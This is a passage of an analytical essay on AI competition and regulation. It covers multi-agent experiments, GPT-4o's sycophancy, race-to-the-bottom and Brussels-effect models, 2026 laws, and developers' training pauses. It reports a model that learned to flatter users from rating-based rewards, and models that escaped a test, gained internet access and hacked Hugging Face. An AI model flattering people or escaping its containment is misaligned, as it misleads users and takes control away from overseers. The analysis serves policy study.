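These tests involved no selection, and Paliskara and colleagues could repair much of the damage. In the clinic, adding three instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. For the group orders, they reran failed sessions but stopped agents from checking out with unread messages. The user got the requested order in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 per cent of reruns without the change. Both remedies need someone with authority over the shared system, and there may be no such person when the agents come from rival companies.

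A shared resource can also go to waste because the agents are too alike. In one test from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had a job to place at one of two sites. The first could finish six jobs and the second two. Once the agents shared a record of success, all nine chose the first site in all 24 repetitions, so three jobs went unfinished while the second site stood idle. Lo and Zhao's model assumes that copies of a system act independently, but these agents didn't. Greater ability may not help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson found that it can make results worse for the group. The agents in that study had to decide at each step whether to try for a resource without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it.

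### What did ChatGPT's users select for?

User feedback has also helped push a commercial model towards a trait its maker did not want. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

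The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, although none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The Decoder reports that the update won the A/B test because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to users' behaviour than to its own staff's judgment.

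OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Training on millions of thumbs-up ratings for pleasant answers can produce a model that always agrees, even if the users who gave those ratings didn't want one. Christiano described this problem in 2019: machine learning optimizes for what is quick to measure.

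In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, and many users demanded it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that chief executive Sam Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

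These users wanted the version that had replaced the April update months earlier, although The Decoder notes that this version had problems with sycophancy too. Their complaints don't show whether they missed its warmth, its familiar style or its readiness to agree.

In October 2025 OpenAI brought back a warmer tone, and its head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, according to The Decoder, which cites the *New York Times*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users had access to the restored model. Fortune (2026) describes thousands of messages about it arriving during a live interview with Altman. OpenAI also said that users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth had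 directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so it deliberately carried the trait into later models.

The traits customers selected for therefore depended on which feedback OpenAI acted on. Ratings and return visits favoured a flattering model, which OpenAI withdrew after the flattery became absurd and people complained publicly. Later complaints and the fear of losing users favoured warmth. Boudry can point out that OpenAI, acting as the breeder, noticed a bad trait and removed it within days. But OpenAI noticed because the flattery was extreme. A milder version could have passed all of the company's tests, since it only began testing new models for sycophancy afterwards.

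### Can people still change the result?

ChatGPT's users made a large company reverse itself twice within days. This is human influence in the sense used here, even if the model had helped to form their wishes. None of the experiments measured this kind of influence. Paliskara and colleagues came closest by recording whether a group dinner order honoured one person's request, which is very different from measuring human influence over an economy or a state.

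The experiments are also small. Only Vallinder and Hughes and Pilgrim and colleagues put populations of agents under selection, and the agents' prompts or strategies changed while the underlying model stayed the same. El and Zou changed the weights of two small models, but neither model earned money that paid for its successor. Most importantly, the researchers kept complete control. Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, could have stopped the decline in accuracy at any time by fining errors.

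In an inexpensive first test, researchers could let agents compete for 25 rounds in some runs and 100 in others, using the market that charges for length. They could then start fining errors and count the rounds until accuracy recovers. If recovery takes longer after 100 rounds, the additional competition has made the trait harder to reverse. This could happen because a single lineage usually takes over, but the new variety added by each rewrite could prevent it.

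But real customers can't change the payment rule of a whole market at will. A larger experiment would make people customers, owners and voters in a simulated economy where AI agents make goods, trade with each other and advise the participants. In one version, people would choose which agents to copy. In another, the choice would depend on sales, and in a third, it would be random. At several points, the researchers would offer the participants a reward for making a particular change, such as moving a third of production from one good to another. The participants could use only their purchases, their votes and their instructions to their agents. The researchers would record how much of the change happened, how long it took and whether the agents talked people out of trying.

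If people's ability to make such changes shrank over time when agents were selected by sales, but not when they were selected at random, competitive selection would be eroding human influence. If that ability held steady as long as the agents served their owners, the result would support Greenblatt and Davidson's view. If it shrank just as fast under random selection, the cause would be people's reliance on the agents, and slowing the competition between them would not help.

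## Do differing national rules drag safety standards down?

Unlike customers, a government can fine every seller in a market for errors at once, but only within its own borders. In the two-firm game, when only one country imposed a fine, its government had a reason to repeal it. If many governments reason like this, safety rules will drift towards those of the most lenient jurisdiction. In some industries, though, rules have spread from the strictest large market to the rest of the world.

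### Two opposite pressures

In a race to the bottom, developers and investors move to places with lenient rules, or threaten to, and other governments relax their rules to keep them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the opposite in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. A company that sells in the European Union has to follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for instance, dropped its own charging port from new iPhones worldwide after the EU required a common one. Other governments may later copy such a rule, partly because their exporters already comply.

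Whether a developer follows strict rules everywhere depends on the size of the strict market and the cost of maintaining a separate version for it. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 100, 30 of it in the strict market, and complying costs a tenth of the profit in any market where it complies. A second version costs 8 to maintain. The developer keeps 90 if it complies everywhere, 89 if it maintains two versions, and 70 if it leaves the strict market, so it complies everywhere. If a second version costs only 3, it sells a laxer one elsewhere. If a second version costs 8 but the strict market brings in only 5 of the 100, it does best to leave that market. Bradford adds that the regulator needs the will and expertise to enforce strict rules, and that the rules should be tied to something that can't easily move, such as consumers.

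It also matters whether a rule covers the product or the way a company makes it. A product rule applies to every seller, wherever it is based. A production rule applies only to laboratories and factories inside the territory, so a company can escape it by moving them, unless the government also bars goods made in ways that break the rule. For AI, a requirement that a person can override a lending system is a product rule, while a limit on how much computing a company uses for research is a production rule. Safety testing falls in between, because the company does it in its own laboratory but a regulator can demand the results as a condition of sale.

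Training a separate AI model for Europe is expensive, but changing a filter or on-screen notice for one country costs very little. Human review is among the easiest features to confine to one country. A software company may build an override button into every copy of its lending system, but a bank can employ people to use it in Germany and not in Texas. The Brussels effect may therefore be weak for the choice the two firms faced.

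### How a low floor can reduce safety

Rules also differ in whom they bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The two firms work together rather than compete, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The developer sets an initial safety level, which the specialist may raise. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm, and neither can evade it.

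The figures below follow from the paper's formulas if total revenue equals the level of safety, the firms split that revenue equally, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
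| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 regardless of what the developer does. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, which saves it about 0.06 and loses it only 0.05 in revenue. The specialist makes the entire safety investment, and the product ends up less safe than it was without a rule. With these numbers, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor. Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor that lowers safety exists whenever both firms get a share of the revenue and only the specialist is regulated.

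The floors in the last row double the level of safety and leave both firms better off. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the developer would end up worse off than if it had never promised. A rule that binds both firms keeps the specialist from investing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

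This argument holds only if buyers pay for safety. If safety mainly protects other people, as with the AI debt collector, the firms have no reason to welcome a safety floor. The model also has only one regulator. But differing national rules can produce the dangerous case in the second row without anyone planning it, when a specialist in a strict country adapts an AI model from a country with no requirements for developers.

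### When regulation helps a race and when it slows one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing through a fixed number of development rounds towards a large prize. In each round they also share a smaller income from their current products. A careful team pays for safety measures and moves at normal speed. A careless team skips these measures and moves faster, but a disaster may wipe out its gains. In any round, an inspector may also catch it and take away that round's income. Some teams start out careful and then copy whatever their rival did last. Teams imitate the strategies that earn the most, so those strategies spread, as they do in the population version of the two-firm game.

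If the prize can be won soon, it far outweighs everything else, and the outcome depends mostly on how much faster careless teams are and how likely they are to fail. In the table, careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. The payoffs are the prize per round of work, scaled so that a careful team that wins alone gets 1.

| Chance that a careless team fails | Two careful teams | One careless, one careful | Two careless teams | Result |
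|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 each | 1.2 and 0 | 0.6 each | Carelessness spreads, and the teams gain |
| 60% | 0.5 each | 0.6 and 0 | 0.3 each | Carelessness spreads, and the teams lose |
| 90% | 0.5 each | 0.15 and 0 | 0.075 each | Caution spreads |

Regulation helps in the middle row, which is another prisoner's dilemma. In the top row it only slows progress, and in the bottom row the teams are careful anyway. If a careless team works s times as fast as a careful one, two careless teams do worse than two careful ones when the chance of failure exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent here. Caution spreads without regulation when careful teams earn more than careless ones against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. This requires a chance of failure above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent here. With more teams, regulation helps over a wider range, because there is more likely to be at least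 one careless team that could win the race, and the range in which caution spreads without regulation disappears.

If the prize is far off, the teams depend on their income from each round, and caution usually spreads unless disasters and inspections are both rare. Han and colleagues find that teams can then be too cautious, because when the risk of disaster is low, less monitoring would speed up innovation and raise their average gains.

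Two assumptions favour these conclusions. The first is that a careful team gets nothing from the prize even when its careless rival fails. If it won the prize in those cases, caution would spread without regulation once the chance of failure exceeded about 54 per cent, instead of 78, and regulators would have less to do. The second is that social welfare is the average gain of the teams, which leaves out people who take no part in the race and makes regulation look less useful than it is. At a 20 per cent chance of failure, where the model implies that regulation only slows progress, carelessness gains each team 0.1. If harm to the public averaged more than 0.1 per team, there would be good reason to regulate.

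The model does not include countries, but its payoffs show how both pressures could arise. In the middle row, with one team in each of two countries, A gets 0 and B gets 0.6 if only A's country enforces caution. A's government could raise A's payoff to 0.3 by repealing the rule. If it keeps the rule and also bars carelessly developed products from its market, which is worth a share m of the prize, B can earn 0.6 × (1 − m) by being careless or 0.5 by being careful. B therefore becomes careful if m is more than a sixth. If careless teams fail only 40 per cent of the time, m must be more than 44 per cent. A country with a large enough market can thus make foreign teams careful, provided its regulator can tell how they developed their products.

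### The rules in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Sellers and users of AI in the EU, wherever the seller is based | Developers of the most capable models must assess risks and report serious incidents; high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, need human oversight | General-purpose rules apply; high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
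| California (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Large developers of similar models | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| US federal government | No general law on the safety of the most capable models | None of this kind | An executive order of December 2025 seeks to block state laws |
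| China | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration before launch, limits on content, labels on AI-generated material | In force since 2023; labelling since September 2025 |

In mid-2026, EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's human oversight requirement, the EU rule that bears most directly on human influence. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that lets software approve its mortgages therefore doesn't have to have someone oversee the system under the Act until December 2027.

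The change looks like a race to the bottom because its supporters spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, but it was also a response to late technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission had asked for standards that would tell companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that they mainly gave Brussels more time. The same amendments eased duties for smaller organisations but tightened the law elsewhere, adding restrictions on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, according to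 ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

In the United States, standards have both risen and fallen without any developer having to leave. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned his California bill, SB 53, into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law before it passed. New York's legislature had approved a stricter bill, but later amendments brought it close to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. The three states have converged on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, a standard higher than most states' but lower than the one New York's lawmakers first approved.

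Companies have also asked for stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This fits Laufer and colleagues' idea that firms may want a rule that also binds others, but a company has other reasons to sound responsible after an embarrassing accident.

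Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an order cannot repeal them. If Congress overrode the states without setting a standard of its own, standards across the country would immediately drop to the lowest level. A federal law with real requirements would raise the standard in the 47 states that have no law of this kind, but might lower it in the other three.

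China's rules are stricter than the American laws in some ways and more lenient in others. They require approval before a public launch, which none of the American laws does, but much of what officials check is political content. The rules mostly don't cover research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A developer that moved from California to China would face fewer disclosure requirements of some kinds but more control over what it launches.

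California may soon provide a better test. In December 2026 a state senator introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers may use for research on advanced AI, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also endorses it, and says it would have been far outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier. SB 27 would give developers a much stronger reason to move their research elsewhere than SB 53 does, because it would restrict the research itself, while SB 53 mostly requires documents, which a company can write anywhere.

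### What does a count of operations measure?

California's law uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

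On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is a reason to doubt California's SB 53, which uses that number as its threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the company clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. SB 53 would then cover Anthropic, but capable Claude models below the threshold would still not be "frontier models" under the law.

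IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports the view of another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training operations alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Much recent progress has come from better algorithms, which get more ability out of each operation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly powerful models.

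Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, matching the EU's. This may be a small case of the Brussels effect, since a company that already has to meet European duties at 10²⁵ gives up less by accepting them at home. McCandlish gave a different reason, which was that the higher threshold misses capable models, and said the lower one would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently.

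EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the opposite worry. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a 10²⁵ cutoff would burden small developers and help rich ones, because it was about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations he associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure undercuts that comparison, at least for Anthropic. Lawmakers can also protect small developers by adding a second condition. SB 27 would apply only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year. More efficient algorithms can shrink a single training run more easily than they can reduce a company's research spending.

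Thresholds of this kind don't cover the companies that use AI. A hospital or bank can remove its human reviewers while running a small model that no law classifies as advanced.

### Prescriptions, chips and weapons

Utah is relaxing a rule about human review to let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. In the pilot, the system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

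The first change removes the wait for approval, and the second removes most of the wages. How much a physician can learn about the error rate before each change depends on the number of patients. If the first 100 patients include no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because at that rate a run of 100 without an error would happen about one time in 20. After 500 patients without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent by the same reasoning. That may be acceptable for acne cream but far too high for heart medicine, so it would be dangerous to copy the schedule for other drugs without changing the numbers.

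States license medical care separately, so a company that moves to Utah gains access only to Utah's patients, about one per cent of Americans. This makes relocation a weak threat. The pressure on other states would come from Utah's example, if patients there got quick and cheap care and voters elsewhere asked for the same. Whether that pressure lowers standards or corrects an excessive one depends on the results of the weekly samples.

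Computing has moved across borders to escape a rule on advanced chips. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese developers rented the same chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

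Developers can shift their computing across borders when the law gives them a strong enough reason, so a race to the bottom in AI is technically easy. But a government that controls a scarce input can still restrict them abroad, even in countries where it has no power to make law. The United States has used this power to hold back a rival, and its licence rule sets no requirements for how carefully models are trained. It could attach safety conditions to the same licences. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that a Chinese draft of October 2026 would also control exports of 23 AI technologies, though not access through websites and apps or technology already public as open source. If both governments keep such controls, developers will find it harder to threaten to move.

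The US government penalised Anthropic for being stricter about the military use of its AI than the government wanted. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

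Here a large buyer used its market power to push a standard down, which is the Brussels effect in reverse. Other developers can see that they may lose government business over a restriction, even one that no law forbids. The government can reasonably reply that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that a private firm's veto over the army would be a strange form of human influence. But Anthropic's conditions also protected citizens from surveillance by that government. If AI systems do whatever the state's officials want, power could become concentrated.

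### Data that would tell the pressures apart

A head office's location is a poor measure of relocation, because a company can move its address to Texas and keep selling to Californians. Researchers should track where developers run their training, where their research staff work and where new AI companies start, for several years before and after a rule takes effect. They would need to compare these companies with similar ones that the rule doesn't cover, since cheap electricity also attracts data centres. If SB 27 passes and research leaves California while sales there continue, that would be good evidence of a race to the bottom. Training runs that cluster just below a legal threshold would show that companies are avoiding a rule without moving, but most developers keep figures on their training runs secret. IT之家 notes that even Anthropic expects publishing its own figures to put it at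 a competitive disadvantage.

To measure the Brussels effect, researchers could compare companies that sell lending software in both the United States and the EU with companies that sell it in the United States but not the EU. If the first group adds override functions and decision records to its American products as December 2027 approaches, and the second does not, European rules are spreading. If the first group adds them only to its European products, separate versions are cheap enough that the rules don't spread. Delayed or cancelled launches in Europe would suggest that some companies find the EU market too small to justify complying. Researchers could run a similar test on New York's rules from January 2027 by checking whether developers publish safety documents for all their models or only for those the law covers.

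Counting laws would be less informative, because legislatures can copy a law's text and leave out its enforcement. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will matter for AI governance well beyond the state. Researchers should therefore also record inspections, penalties, and whether a company threatened to leave before lawmakers weakened a bill.

To measure human influence, researchers could most usefully count how many people American banks employ to review automated decisions and how often those people overturn one. American software might gain an override button because Europeans required it, while American banks, under no such requirement, employ nobody to use it.

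## Can competing developers and states slow down together?

A developer that faces stricter limits than its rivals can lobby against those limits or ask its rivals to accept them too. In September 2026 the heads of the four biggest American AI companies said they favoured a slower pace. A long-standing model of AI races explains why they might fail to slow down even if they mean it.

### A race in which caution costs speed

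In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

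Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 1 percentage point raises its chance of finishing first by 0.5 points. With two teams, each finishes first half the time, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 points. This cancels the gain, and neither team has a reason to move from full safety. With five teams, each finishes first only one time in five, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.2 points, while the gain is still 0.5. All five cut their precautions until safety has fallen to 40 percent, where finishing first is worth so much less that the gain has also dropped to 0.2 points.

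The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' relative capabilities is dangerous because the leader can work out how far it must cut safety to stay ahead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2, because that team prefers a slim chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3. If enmity is 0.5, the second team minds losing less, and the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6.

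There are exceptions. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams run a 42 per cent risk when they know everything about each other, compared with 56 per cent when each knows only its own capability. If µ is 6, with the same enmity and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

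Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust or agree to take more precautions than they would alone. They also see some value in keeping capabilities secret, but concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Inspectors could ease this conflict by confirming a developer's precautions without revealing how close it is to its next AI system. In the paper's model, any AI that works is a success, even one that leaves most people with no say, so its definition of harm is too narrow for the question of human influence.

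### What can hold an agreement together

The teams in the racing model meet only once. In the two-firm game, a firm that drops human review while its rival keeps it earns 4 instead of 3. But if the firms meet repeatedly and the rival responds by dropping review for good, the firm that cheated gains 1 at first and then loses 1 in every later round. Both firms therefore do better by keeping their agreement if there is always at least an even chance of another round. If cheating takes two rounds to notice, that chance must be at least 71 per cent. Fast inspection can therefore sustain agreements that would otherwise collapse, but it can't help much if the next round may settle the contest permanently.

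Fear of a shared disaster doesn't always change what a firm does without an agreement. Suppose each firm that drops review has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident in which both firms lose 8. Dropping review then loses a firm 0.8 on average but gains it 1, so both drop it and end up with 0.4 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both kept it. The risk of an accident makes an agreement far more valuable to them, but they still need one. Both would keep review without an agreement only if each firm stood to lose more than 10 in an accident.

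David Krueger adds that rivals who would all gain from a deal may fail to agree on how to split the gain. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to two countries together. The leader demands 8 because it expects to win the race, and the follower demands 5 because the deal also needs its signature. Their demands add up to 13, so they reach no deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made an offer with this weakness in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. The United States would have good reason to agree to that, but it is harder to see what China would gain apart from a lower risk of disaster.

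### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Under the changes that followed, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company trains its top models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 28 September, during this second pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

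On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had preceded the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

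Amodei considers six weeks very substantial. He notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. In the group's model, the six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the company learned in December.

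Both assessments can be right. A six-week delay uses up much of a lead that lasts a few months, but it barely changes when the danger arrives. A company that delays a run alone may therefore give up weeks of its lead in exchange for a few more days for everyone else and whatever it gains in security and alignment.

The 14-day wait would do more, because it applies again with every new model. The group's forecasting model predicts that keeping the wait in place throughout the time AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that imposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by medians of about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively, generously assuming the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small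 improvement.

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect customers, but it wouldn't end the race, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic said in its response that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

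### Did competition force anyone's hand?

Anthropic's decision to delay its run shows that competition leaves developers some choice. It delayed the run less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors had every reason to watch its position. But competition may still limit how long a developer can wait. A six-week delay fits within a gap of a few months, and Amodei himself writes that the lead over China limits how much developers in democracies can slow down. A developer with some slack can use it for safety, like the companies in Alexander's examples that have patents or loyal customers. The pauses don't show what happens when that slack runs out.

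The companies also had motives that had little to do with restraint. A developer whose model had reached the internet without the developer's permission would want to pause and investigate, even without rivals or regulators. Stronger security for model weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September that Amodei was very concerned about all this but not concerned enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. OpenAI did postpone its own share sale. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

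Rivals answered Amodei's September essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its general direction. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know they were only trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that they needed outside help to make their AI safe.

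One promise has since led to matching action. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with offices, badges and laptops who check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This took two months, and OpenAI did it without visibly losing any of its lead. A rival would have to give up more to join Anthropic's six-week delay, and Lotz mentions none that did. OpenAI had said in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that it would soon publish detailed proposals for pacing. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI issued a proposal for shared safety standards.

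The law may be one obstacle. Amodei thinks some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, while Altman told reporters that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Each is right about a different step, since a developer can let inspectors in or delay its own model without asking anyone, but an agreement between two developers on when to release their products is what antitrust law exists to prevent. The law has a good reason to prevent it, because a joint speed limit could protect the current leaders from newcomers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

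### Raising standards without a regulator

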